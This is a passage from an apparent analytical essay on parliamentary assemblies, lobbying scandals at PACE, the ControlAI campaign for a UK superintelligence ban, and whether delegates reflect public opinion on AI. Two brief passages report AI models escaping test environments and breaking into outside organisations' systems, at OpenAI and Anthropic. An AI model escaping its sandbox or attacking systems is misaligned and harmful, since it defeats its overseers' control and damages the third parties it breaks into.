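Lindblad's account fits a theory that the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff published in 2006. They argued that lobbyists seldom change politicians' minds and mostly give information and labour to those who already agree with them, which they called a "legislative subsidy". On this view, a member can be sincere in every speech and still distort the debate, because a sponsor has paid for one side to do more work than the other.

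### Punishing people who belong to another parliament

National parliaments choose PACE's delegates, so PACE could withdraw only the rights it had itself granted. *Allegations of corruption within the Assembly*, a PACE announcement from 2018, lists the penalties for four sitting members. The rules committee barred Agramunt for ten years from writing reports, observing elections or chairing committees, and barred Seyidov, Cezar Florin Preda of Romania and Jordi Xuclà of Spain from the same activities for two years. All four remained members and could still speak. The committee penalised former members more harshly, banning fourteen of them from the premises for life, according to PACE's *Committee deprives fourteen former members of the right to access*.

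PACE's 2018 resolution, *Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body*, called the allegations "now indisputable" and said that authorities and delegations from other member states had clearly used similar practices. The investigators had received allegations about eight other countries, including Russia and Türkiye, but lacked the time and powers to investigate them thoroughly. Azerbaijan may therefore have stood out mainly because its practices were exposed.

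The criminal courts took much longer. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that in 2021 a Milan court sentenced Volontè to four years in prison for taking bribes. An appeal court then ended the case because the time limit for prosecution had passed, according to *Luca Volontè*, an online encyclopedia article. A Munich court convicted Lintner in 2025, and Transparency International complained that this had taken over a decade. JAMnews' *Ex-German MP convicted of taking bribes from Azerbaijan receives suspended sentence* reported that a second former member of the Bundestag, Axel Fischer, received a 14-month suspended sentence.

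Lintner admitted forwarding Azerbaijani payments to another member of the Bundestag, who has since died. He told the court he had thought it "the kind of lobbying that is still practically omnipresent today", blue News reported. The defence failed, but it had some basis, because in 2018 the investigators had themselves classed him as a paid lobbyist rather than as someone they suspected of corruption.

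### Who has to declare what?

PACE had rules on gifts, but hardly any members followed them. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, found that members could get around the rules too easily and counted only two declarations of gifts. By 2018 the total was six, and three of those were made on one day for gifts too small to need declaring. Some members apparently believed that only their own parliament's rules applied to them. National parliaments did not always cooperate. For example, when PACE's staff asked Lintner's parliament about his unexplained trips to Azerbaijan, it refused to provide the information.

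In 2017 PACE decided to set up a register of lobbyists, control outsiders' access to its meetings and end special advantages for former members who are paid to lobby. Members must also declare their interests every year, but many have done so late. PACE's alphabetical list of members who missed the deadline has at least 16 names, counting only those up to "Be" (*List of members of the Parliamentary Assembly who have not submitted their*, 2024).

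Frank Schwabe, the German member who had challenged Azerbaijan's credentials in 2024, proposed the latest revision. In *Respect for the rule of law and the fight against corruption*, Schwabe (2025) proposed that members declare within 30 days any gift or benefit worth more than €200, including travel and hotels. Members who declared nothing for the year could not become rapporteurs, chair committees or observe elections. If a member declared nothing for two years, the Assembly's president would write to the speaker of that member's national parliament to ask whether the member should stay on the delegation. A panel of former judges could establish the facts in serious cases. On 9 April 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution to strengthen its ethics rules, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s Parliamentary Assembly strengthens its rules on ethics*.

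These rules would have made Volontè's position harder, though not impossible. He could have completed the form by declaring a consultancy on agricultural issues. Under Schwabe's draft, staff would therefore also check declarations for obvious omissions, starting with those of members who hold office. Such a check might have led someone to question why an Azerbaijani politician was paying the chairman of the EPP group €1 million a year for farming advice.

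The IPU seems to require much less of its delegates than PACE does. Its harassment policy applies to everyone at its Assemblies and events. Its anti-corruption rules are narrower, because its misconduct policy defines misconduct as a failure by staff or outside contractors to meet their obligations. Amendments drawn up for the IPU's October 2024 Assembly proposed an Oversight and Ethics Committee to enforce the harassment policy and a code of conduct for "governance officials". An ordinary delegate who submits an amendment on AI is neither a contractor nor, on a natural reading, a governance official. She does not appear to have to tell the IPU who paid for her hotel or whether she advises a technology company.

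A delegate's own parliament may require her to declare her interests, and in some countries the rules are strict. But the Lintner case shows the weakness of relying on national rules, because delegates from other countries, who are most affected by a hidden interest, may not be able to find out about it. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly has a similar gap. It cannot discipline members for what they do outside the chamber, and its secretary general can only refer harassment complaints to the head of the delegation and the Assembly's leadership.

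### Hosts, donors and secretariats

A host state can influence a meeting by controlling who enters the country. When the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly met in Helsinki in July 2015, Finland refused entry to several Russian delegates who were under EU sanctions, including the speaker of the Duma, and Russia's whole delegation stayed away. Finland had legal reasons, but its decision had the same effect on the debate as a refusal of the delegation's credentials, without a vote by the Assembly.

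Hosts can also help to set the programme. In Kuala Lumpur the Parliament of Malaysia was one of the four organisers. Malaysia has been trying to attract data centres, especially to the state of Johor, so it might have preferred a declaration that did not mention limits on AI. But the IPU reported that participants expressed deep concern about AI's unchecked evolution, and they called for "red lines" in their declaration. If the host tried to soften the text, it had little success, though the declaration did not specify the red lines, which may have suited the host. Parliaments also paid for their own delegates, which removed the most obvious way for the host to win their favour, but poorer parliaments may have sent only one person or nobody as a result.

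Donors also influence what a small secretariat works on when they fund a particular programme. The donation agreement between China's National People's Congress and the IPU concerned sustainability, according to the headline in BGIPU's *Activities*, which gives no reason to think that it affects the IPU's work on AI. A similar gift for AI briefings, from a parliament or a company, would deserve more attention.

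The IPU secretariat probably has the most influence when the subject is technical. It has published an issue brief on extreme risks from AI, with practical steps for lawmakers. A delegate from a parliament with no AI adviser may read little else before a debate. But briefing has limits, since the 2024 amendments show no influence from Yoshua Bengio's talk to the rapporteurs' workshop.

### Networks that lawmakers join by invitation

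The organiser of a self-selected network decides far more than a secretariat does, including who attends. Parliamentarians for Global Action, which dates from the late 1970s and now has an initiative on AI, is one of the oldest such networks. It has about 1,200 members from different parties and well over 100 parliaments, who join as individuals. It is best known for its campaign for the International Criminal Court. European governments and private foundations have provided much of its money, so a member who is independent of her own government may still attend meetings that another government has paid for.

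The Institute of AI works with legislators only on AI. It said in *IoAI announces collaboration with WEF on Global AI Action Alliance* that it wanted to make sure "legislators understand the technology". The alliance it joined belongs to the World Economic Forum, which gets most of its income from large companies. Joining the alliance does not mean that the institute takes money from it. The institute's aims are easier to establish than who funds it, how many lawmakers belong to it and which parties they come from.

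The AI caucus at the Athens Democracy Forum is much smaller. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's plan for its second year, *From AI Awareness to Adaptive Politics* (2026), limits the group to fewer than 25 politicians and senior staff, some of them returning from the year before. The plan lists five private sessions and the organisations leading them, and describes the division of roles as "MPs speak candidly; partners hold the floor". It lists no funders and does not give participants' parties. One of the organisations leading sessions, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, depends largely on British government money.

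The caucus's sessions teach politicians how to use AI in their own offices and have little to do with limiting frontier AI. Each participant is supposed to leave with a draft office policy and two or three reforms, based on the Westminster Foundation's guidelines, to champion in parliament over the next year. Participants also use their own documents to build a "custom GPT", a feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT. This may leave lawmakers dependent on a product whose maker they will later have to regulate, although another session covers open and locally hosted alternatives and there is no sign that OpenAI was involved in the programme.

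The format matters even if nobody has bad intentions. The organisers chose a practical subject and invited speakers who know it well. If they had invited ControlAI instead, the same 25 people might have spent the three days discussing human extinction.

### The campaign for a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI's coalition is larger and more openly political. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. These figures do not give a success rate for the briefings, because lawmakers can sign on without one and the group gives no count of supporters in the United States or Germany.

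Parliamentarians decide for themselves whether to support ControlAI's campaign, though the group chooses whom to approach. It describes superintelligent AI as more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and believes that nobody would be able to control it. The four British supporters it shows by name and picture are Jonathan Camrose, a former minister for AI, and John Whittingdale, both Conservatives; Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat; and Anneliese Dodds, of Labour. ControlAI is a non-profit, but the campaign's funders are harder to identify than its supporters.

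In 2026 ControlAI moved from statements to legislation. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that the group wrote a bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that lawmakers who supported the campaign would introduce it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. Mondaq (2026) reported that the bill defines this by danger rather than intelligence, covering any AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or disable the relevant human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" to such systems, meaning resources that could materially contribute to building one. People who broke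 the ban could face large fines or prison. The government would have to seek an international agreement on a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told the House of Commons that no company, government or individual knew how to keep such a system under control.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Their letter, which ControlAI published, also urged him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". Fifteen signatories were former ministers, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. The government refused to back the bill and called it the wrong approach. Parliament scheduled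 a second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

The government also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords to give ministers last-resort powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere. The same objection applies to a British ban on superintelligence, which is presumably why Sobel's bill includes the duty to negotiate.

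### Freer of governments, but sent by nobody

Unlike the IPU's resolution on AI, the letter shows named politicians disagreeing with their government. Sobel and John McDonnell, who also signed, were asking a Labour prime minister to do something his government opposed. Lawmakers who take orders from ministers would be unlikely to do that. The signatories also had little to gain, since prime ministers rarely reward people for lobbying them in public.

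Independence from the government doesn't show whom the parliamentarians represented. Even if all 125 supporters sit at Westminster, they make up less than a tenth of its 650 MPs and more than 700 peers, and the letter's signatories make up about a twentieth. The others may disagree, be unaware of the campaign or avoid signing letters. A list of supporters doesn't distinguish between these groups, while a vote in the Commons would at least record the opponents.

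Many of the supporters also have no voters. Four of the letter's best-known signatories, Robin Butler (a former head of the civil service), Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Floella Benjamin, sit in the unelected House of Lords. Unlike the imaginary young opposition politician who signed a treaty letter, Goldsmith cannot be voted out for signing, which makes him freer of party whips but also less answerable to the public.

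ControlAI says that lawmakers joined its campaign partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public. These messages are a real link to voters that IPU delegates seldom have. But ControlAI provides the tool people use to send them, so the number of messages depends on how well the group mobilises supporters as well as on how many people are worried. Polls are a better guide to what most people think about superintelligence.

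The drafting makes it fair to ask whether the bill reflects Sobel's views or ControlAI's. Sobel may have agreed with all of it before he saw the text, and a backbencher without a government department to support him needs help to write a technical law. Recent events also gave him reasons for concern that did not come from ControlAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that some of its own models had compromised three organisations during tests.

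Still, ControlAI chose the remedy it argues for in its briefings, which is prohibition. A lawmaker who wanted licensing, mandatory testing or slower development would have had to find other experts and another drafter. The group is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are proposing one. If several parliaments debate bills that began with the same drafter, this is weaker evidence of a shared opinion among lawmakers than if each had arrived at a ban separately.

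ControlAI differs greatly from Azerbaijan's lobbyists. It announced that it had written the bill, and it has published the draft and the names of the bill's supporters, so British voters who dislike the bill know who is responsible. There is no evidence that ControlAI paid any of the supporters.

### Do companies pass the same test?

Companies also brief lawmakers, sponsor groups and draft amendments. The best-known example in the European Parliament is that of Louis Michel, a Belgian member. LobbyControl's *Mind the Gap* cites him as a case of members filing amendments drafted by industry lobby groups. In 2013 his office submitted more than 200 amendments to the EU's data protection law, many of which would have weakened it. Michel said that an assistant had filed them without his knowledge, and the assistant resigned.

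Sobel and Michel both put forward text that someone else had written. It was publicly known who had drafted Sobel's bill, but outsiders had to compare documents to find the industry's wording in Michel's amendments. The same comparison would be much harder at the IPU, whose amendments carry only a country's name.

Britain's all-party parliamentary group on AI resembles ControlAI's coalition, but companies fund it. Such groups are informal, and members of either house can join. The AI group began in 2017. A think tank called the Big Innovation Centre was its secretariat and organised its meetings, paid for by companies that sell AI or advise on it. Sponsors have included Deloitte, Microsoft and PwC. Like Sobel's supporters, the group's members had no authority to speak for Parliament. However, Parliament publishes a register of who funds such groups, and since March 2024 it has barred foreign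 governments from providing or paying for their secretariats. A similar safeguard might have helped PACE in 2012.

Companies have some advantages that campaign groups lack. They know things about their own models that nobody else does, and lawmakers need to hear from them to regulate the models sensibly. They can also reach a delegate through her government. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper for EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and the public learned of the paper only the next year. In late 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued against strict rules for foundation models while he advised the French AI company Mistral and held shares in it. The French government took the same side and may have had its own reasons, but a French delegate who repeated the government's position abroad would also have been repeating Mistral's, perhaps without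 knowing it.

In the United States, companies and investors can appeal directly to voters. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, spends money on elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A member of Congress who speaks about extreme risks at an IPU webinar may face the fund's advertising at home.

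Parliamentarians do not always agree with the companies that sponsor their groups. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, was a founding co-chair of the company-funded group and met its corporate sponsors for years, yet he supports ControlAI's campaign to ban superintelligence, which the sponsors' industry is trying to build. As a peer, though, he has never needed donations to fight an election.

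## Do delegates resemble the public and share its views on AI?

Who chooses or lobbies delegates would matter less if delegates resembled the public closely enough to share its experience and opinions. The IPU publishes enough about its Assemblies to compare delegates with the public by sex and, roughly, by age. Their views on AI are much harder to compare, because hardly anyone has asked delegates and the people they represent the same question.

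### More women than in parliament, fewer young members

The Geneva figures below come from the IPU's record of its October 2025 Assembly, the Istanbul figures from IPU (2026), and the Arusha figure from BGIPU. The share of younger members in all parliaments comes from a 2021 IPU count. The last row is a rough estimate based on UN population figures.

| Group | Women | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates in Geneva, October 2025 | 37.2% | 13.7% |
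| Delegates in Istanbul, April 2026 | 36% | 12.5% |
| Delegates in Arusha, October 2026 | 39.4% | no figure |
| Members of all national parliaments | 27.5% | 17.5% (aged 40 or under) |
| The world's adults | about 50% | nearly half |

Of the 678 delegates whom parliaments sent to Istanbul, 244 were women. Choosing delegates at random from among members of parliament would have produced about 186 women, and an even split would have required 339. Women's share of delegates was therefore a little over a third of the way from their share of the world's parliamentarians to their share of its population. The IPU's penalty for single-sex delegations may have helped, although ten delegations of two or more people were still all male, including those of Brazil and Croatia. In Arusha, women's share of delegates was slightly above the previous record of 39%, set in Madrid in 2021 and equalled in Nusa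 Dua in 2022.

Delegates are less often under 40 than members of parliament in general, probably because parliaments tend to send senior people. The IPU's Forum of Young Parliamentarians advocates a target of 15% of delegates under 40 at IPU Assemblies, and the average for 2025 was 14.1%, according to the IPU's report on that year. Even if the Assemblies met the target, delegates would be older than the members of the parliaments that sent them. People aged 30 or under make up 2.8% of the world's parliamentarians but about a quarter of its adults.

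Older figures show a much higher share of young members, but only because the IPU used to define "young" differently. BGIPU reported that nearly 32% of the members present at the 2022 Assembly in Kigali were "young", which then meant under 45.

These gaps may have opposite effects on an Assembly's views of AI. In many countries, women and older people worry about AI more than men and younger people do. Having too few women might therefore make an Assembly more enthusiastic about AI than the public, while having too few young members might make it more worried. The table doesn't show which effect is larger, or whether the experience of being a politician removes either one.

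### Who was in Kuala Lumpur?

The IPU's provisional list for the November 2025 conference has 194 people from parliaments, slightly fewer than the declaration counted:

| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of national parliaments | 89 |
| Members of state, provincial and devolved legislatures | 28 |
| Parliamentary staff | 77 |

At most 109 of the 117 members held elected office. Monarchs appointed seven of the other eight: three Jordanian senators, two members of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and two of Qatar's. The eighth, the president of Lesotho's Senate, came from a chamber of chiefs and royal nominees. The 109 include a Thai senator whom other candidates chose without a public vote, and members of partly appointed chambers in Algeria, Cameroon and Equatorial Guinea. At least two fifths of the people on the list therefore did not attend as elected legislators.

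Thirteen countries sent only staff, among them Hungary, New Zealand and Tanzania. The Legislative Assembly of Tonga named its deputy clerk and an IT officer as its representatives. Staff had good reason to attend, since one of the two programme tracks the CPA described was about using AI inside parliaments, and an IT officer can contribute more to that than most politicians.

All nine Australian members came from state and territory legislatures. Of India's four, one came from the legislature of Punjab and three from that of Meghalaya, a state with just over three million people. No legislator from the United States or China is on the list, though Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft each sent someone.

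The list is incomplete. It covers 59 countries, six fewer than the declaration, and omits the Malaysian hosts. An earlier version, which the IPU updated on 21 November, listed six Malaysian members and one from India's upper house. Adding them would raise the share of members slightly.

### What nobody counts

The IPU's participation figures cover women, young members and presiding officers, but not party. The Kuala Lumpur list does not give party either, and its only clear sign of political allegiance is the title of one Meghalaya member, "Government Deputy Chief Whip". Readers could look up the other members' parties individually. Luxembourg and Portugal, for instance, each sent one member of a governing party and two from opposition parties. Doing this for a whole Assembly would take weeks. The share of opposition members is probably the most useful missing number for judging whether delegates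 speak for their governments.

Some delegates are members of their governments. Fiji's minister for women, Sashi Kiran, took part in the Arusha Assembly, according to FBC News' *AI risks to children raise concern*. A minister who sits in parliament can attend as one of its members, but cannot easily criticise the government's AI policy. Kiran nevertheless said on her return that scientists increasingly saw AI, like climate change, as a serious threat to the future.

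Delegates' technical training is also unrecorded, though it is less clear that this matters to whether they resemble the public. Most voters have no such training, so a delegation of computer scientists would resemble them less than one of teachers and lawyers. According to Aydın, Margareta Cederfelt, the Swedish member, argued in Istanbul that parliamentarians can make laws and oversee governments without being technology experts. That is fair as long as they can consult people who are.

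### The more delegates had to agree, the less they said

Since 2024 the IPU and its members have published several texts that touch on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Text | Who approved it | Closest it comes to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on AI and democracy, October 2024 | The Assembly, unanimously | "mitigating risks to humanity" |
| Kuala Lumpur Declaration, November 2025 | Conference participants, including staff | Agreement on safety measures and unspecified "red lines" |
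| Motion on AI, April 2026 | One standing committee | Risks that need "urgent, informed and sustained" engagement |
| Opinion article, September 2026 | Its signatories, including the IPU's president and secretary general | Democratic decisions on which risks to accept |
| IPU web page on AI, November 2026 | No recorded vote | "potential extinction-level events" |

In the 2024 resolution, the phrase about humanity comes in a paragraph on international cooperation, next to a request to reduce technological disparities between nations. The delegates did not mention loss of human control, AI help with biological weapons, tests before release or a power to stop a dangerous system. Most of their other requests, such as cybersecurity standards and rules requiring companies to disclose how they use data, would apply to all AI, including frontier models. The resolution's subject was democracy, human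 rights and the rule of law, which partly explains these omissions. But human extinction would end all three, and the committee went beyond that subject when it listed epidemic prevention and climate change among the things AI might help with.

The participants in Kuala Lumpur were more worried about speed. They said that societies were falling further behind AI development and might not have long to shape the technology. The harms they listed were lost trust in elections and institutions, inequality, discrimination, climate change and a wider gap between countries. They added that they did "not accept the concentration of power in the hands of a few actors". No recommendation specifically addressed the most capable models.

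In Istanbul, the committee's debate focused on sexual images that AI generates without the consent of the people shown, but Michelle Rempel Garner also warned that models could now reason, correct their own mistakes and plan over long periods. None of this became a specific demand in the IPU motion. At a smaller meeting the day before, Alexander Read, a consultant to the IPU, told its working group on science and technology that existing tests could not reliably predict how AI would behave in the real world.

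The strongest language is on the IPU's own web page, which calls extinction-level events a particularly alarming risk. The IPU's announcement of a webinar on extreme risks also referred to a growing body of opinion that some uses and capabilities of AI are too dangerous to permit at all. The IPU did not attribute that opinion to its member parliaments, and no Assembly has voted on it. It would also be wrong to quote the web page as the view of the world's parliamentarians.

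Timing explains part of the difference, since AI was much more capable in late 2026 than in October 2024. A text that more than a hundred delegations must agree on also has weaker wording than an article that a handful of officials sign. Delegates have not taken a collective position on frontier AI that anyone could compare in detail with public opinion.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters have asked about these subjects more directly. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 25 countries. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 47 with the consultancy KPMG. Gallup and NBC News polled Americans, as did the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. YouGov polled Britons for ControlAI, another advocacy group. The table gives the questions in shortened form.

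| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Median: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Is regulation of AI necessary? | 70% yes |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it faster with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% faster |
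| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove that AI is safe before release? | 87% yes |
| The same poll | The same adults | Should the law ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |
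| NBC News, March 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits? | 57% yes, 34% no |

IPU delegates and the public seem to agree on AI rules in general. In a 2024 resolution, the IPU Assembly expressed concern about the lack of comprehensive legislation and how slowly the global community was developing rules, and it asked parliaments for strong legal frameworks. The resolution also covers many everyday worries, with a paragraph on jobs and several on disinformation and deepfakes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that it could be used to cause political chaos.

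The difference is over the most advanced systems. A clear majority of Britons and Americans in these polls wanted proof of safety, a ban, or both, while delegates asked for neither. This doesn't show that delegates disagree, because nobody proposed a ban or a safety test for them to reject. The Kuala Lumpur participants, who wanted red lines, may well have had something similar in mind. But no text that delegates have adopted at the IPU calls for a safety test before release.

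### Why a poll is not an instruction

Poll results depend heavily on the question. In the YouGov poll, support for requiring proof of safety and support for a ban differed by 27 percentage points, though the same people answered both questions on the same days. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would welcome it once it was safe. A delegate could vote against a permanent ban and still agree with many people in that 64%.

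The verb in a survey question also affects the answers. In a 1940 American experiment, Donald Rugg asked one group whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. He asked another group whether it should allow them, and 75% said no. "Forbid" evidently sounds harsher than "not allow", although the two have the same effect. Campaigners on AI can choose between a "ban" and a "pause until proven safe", and their opponents can mention lost jobs or competition with China.

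In Ilse Varga's imaginary country, two thirds of the public favoured a treaty to limit frontier AI. Suppose support would have dropped to 45% if the question had mentioned the data centres the country would lose. Neither figure would be the true level of support. The second question is closer to the choice her government faces, but only if the country really would lose its data centres under the treaty, and the ministry has an interest in exaggerating that loss.

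The answer also depends on which public a delegate is compared with. In the Pew survey, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew also found that 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22% in Greece did. An Indian delegate who repeats the ministry's line on AI may therefore be doing roughly what most Indians would want, while a Greek delegate who does the same has much less reason to think that most Greeks would agree.

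For most delegates, there is little polling to compare their views with. Pew surveyed 25 countries, 24 of which are among the IPU's 184 members. The survey covered only 12 of the 59 countries on the Kuala Lumpur list, and three of those, Australia, Hungary and India, had no member of the national parliament there, which leaves nine. Polls are also scarcest in countries where people cannot vote their government out, which is where they would be most informative, and some respondents in those countries may not answer honestly.

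A delegate with a free mandate can disagree with public opinion, even when a good poll has measured it, provided she explains why. She might oppose a ban on superintelligence because she thinks other countries would ignore it, or support one while most of her voters are still enthusiastic about AI. The free mandate is a much weaker defence for a delegate who has never taken a position.

### What legislators think

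Surveys that put these questions to national legislators are hard to find, although the IPU has the means to reach them. Its *World e-Parliament Report 2026* draws on data from 118 parliaments and chambers, but the data cover how these institutions use digital technology and don't measure their members' opinions.

The closest large survey is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz and colleagues, 2025), which questioned about 500 local officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved to majority support between the two years, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The respondents run counties and towns, so the study is weak evidence about a senator at an IPU Assembly. The surveys also predate most current concerns about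 frontier models.

Votes and reports offer a partial substitute. In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. In it, members called for an international agreement on technologies with major global consequences for security and society, modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*. Some members probably voted for or against the resolution because it also covered election law, European technology and a new AI observatory within the parliament, so the vote does not show that two thirds of them support such a treaty.

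In September 2026, the British parliament's joint committee on human rights asked for a new AI law and wanted authorities to be able to evaluate models before companies put them on the market, as RTP's *Comissão parlamentar britânica defende nova legislação para controlar IA* reported. This proposal is close to the safety test that 87% of Britons favoured, and much more specific than anything IPU delegates have agreed on.

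Legislators who want to follow public opinion may also misjudge it. For *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate what voters thought about various policies. The politicians made large errors, often got the majority's position wrong, and did hardly better than ordinary citizens. They also misjudged their own parties' voters. The study wasn't about AI, but there is little reason to expect better estimates on an issue that is newer and seldom decides elections. Cederfelt was probably right when she told the Istanbul meeting that the people expected parliamentarians to act, but she may not have known which action they wanted.

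### A fair test of agreement

To find out whether delegates share the public's views on AI, a researcher would have to ask delegates and a random sample of the public in their own countries the same question in the same month. The timing matters because most of the polls above predate July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and opinion may have changed since.

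The survey question should describe a decision that delegates could face, such as whether to support a treaty clause requiring independent tests before a frontier model's release. Half of the respondents should see the question with the decision's likely costs and half without. If delegates and the public differ on both versions, the wording is unlikely to be the cause.

If one small delegation disagrees with the public, that proves very little, because the mismatch could easily arise by chance. The Istanbul delegations had about five members each. Suppose that 60% of a country's people support the clause, and that the country sends five people drawn at random from the whole population. The chance that at most two of them support it is 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³, or about 32%. Nearly a third of random delegations would therefore have a majority against the public's view, so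 a researcher would have to combine many delegations to test whether delegates share the public's views.

Combining results across countries can hide poor representation. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Weissberg distinguished between a legislator who agrees with her own constituents and a legislature that agrees with the whole public. If Italian delegates were less worried about AI than Italians and South Korean delegates more worried than South Koreans, the differences could cancel out, and the Assembly would seem to match the public closely although neither country's voters were well represented. The researcher would have to report both measures, and also survey members of parliament who did not attend, to find out whether a gap came from the choice of delegates or already existed in parliament.

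Delegates should answer the survey in private and then vote on the record. A delegate who favours the clause in the survey but votes against it in the Assembly is under pressure or has reasons the survey did not capture.

Even then, the test would compare a delegate who has perhaps read a briefing with voters who may never have thought about the subject. One remedy is to give a random group of citizens the same briefing and a few days to discuss it before they answer. The Kuala Lumpur participants made a related recommendation when they asked parliaments to hold "inclusive national dialogues to define shared values and ethical boundaries on AI". If several parliaments held such dialogues, using the same questions, before their delegates next voted on AI, voters could compare the delegates' votes with the results.

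## Why do critics say these assemblies give governments cover, and are they right?

Even delegates who shared every opinion of the public would make little difference if governments could ignore their assembly. Critics suspect that governments made these assemblies weak on purpose. On this view, governments know that people associate parliaments with democracy, so they attach a body resembling a parliament to an international organisation, give it hardly any power and go on deciding as before. Delegates who believe they are holding governments to account then help those governments look accountable when they are not.

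Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise of International Parliaments*, give the most careful version of this suspicion, which they call strategic legitimation. They ask why about a third of the more important international organisations have a parliamentary body, when governments usually hand tasks to international bodies for expertise, impartial judgement or better enforcement. Parliaments offer little of any of these, because elections change their membership, they include the government's opponents, and their members are generalists.

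### Which organisations get a parliament?

*The rise of international parliamentary institutions* (Rocabert, Schimmelfennig and colleagues, 2018), an earlier article by members of the same team, tested the explanation on 73 international organisations between 1945 and 2010. It included each organisation only when its members reformed its treaty, which gave 217 observations. Counting every year would have treated years without any change as real chances to create a parliament.

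They classed an organisation as general-purpose if its treaty had open-ended aims, usually including building a regional community, and as task-specific if it had a defined problem to solve. They measured authority with an existing index of what an organisation's secretariat may carry out, propose and decide, and recorded what share of the member states were democracies.

Of the 31 general-purpose organisations, 22 had a parliamentary body, compared with 3 of the 42 task-specific ones. In the main statistical model, being general-purpose multiplied the odds of having one by about 22 (coefficient 3.11), which would raise a 10% chance to about 71%. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true multiple could plausibly be anything from under 2 to almost 300. A comparison of otherwise similar organisations gave a smaller difference of 27 percentage points.

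The secretariat's authority made no detectable difference, which counts against a more flattering explanation, that governments create these bodies to monitor powerful international officials. Democratic membership seemed to matter in the main model, but the effect disappeared with a different index of democracy.

*The International Parliamentary Institutions Dataset* covers 54 parliamentary bodies up to 2019 and also records their powers, such as whether they receive information, must be consulted, share in making law or have a say in appointments. According to Rocabert and colleagues, the typical body can receive information about the organisation's affairs and offer advice. Only the European Parliament and the East African Legislative Assembly share lawmaking with governments, and governments have to consult only six bodies before changing a treaty. Only one in five bodies gained powers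 after its creation, and the gains were usually small.

One result is more favourable to governments. *The emergence of international parliamentary institutions*, the book's statistical chapter, found that parliamentary bodies had stronger legislative powers where the organisation had more authority. Governments therefore seem more willing to give a parliament real work when the organisation's decisions matter more. But so few of these bodies have legislative powers that the finding must depend on a handful of cases.

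The statistics cannot show motive. Organisations with broad aims may have more for parliamentarians to discuss, and the researchers say their models do not establish cause. Their account of ECOWAS, the West African economic community, is better evidence of motive. ECOWAS governments agreed to create a parliament in a new treaty in 1993, when few of them were democratic, and took much of the design from the European Union. The parliament first met eight years later, and the direct elections provided for in the treaty had still not taken place when the article appeared. The mostly democratic Pacific Islands Forum, by contrast, let a proposal from New Zealand lapse in the 1980s and dismissed one from Vanuatu in 1995.

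### The IPU began differently

Members of parliament, not governments, founded the IPU. Kissling's history, *Inter-Parliamentary Union*, traces it to two parliamentarians from the nineteenth-century peace movement, William Randal Cremer of Britain and Frédéric Passy of France. About a hundred parliamentarians from nine countries met in Paris in June 1889 to press for arbitration between states. Albert Gobat, a Swiss politician and the IPU's secretary general at the time, wrote in 1895 that the aim was to reduce the role of diplomacy and increase the influence of parliaments.

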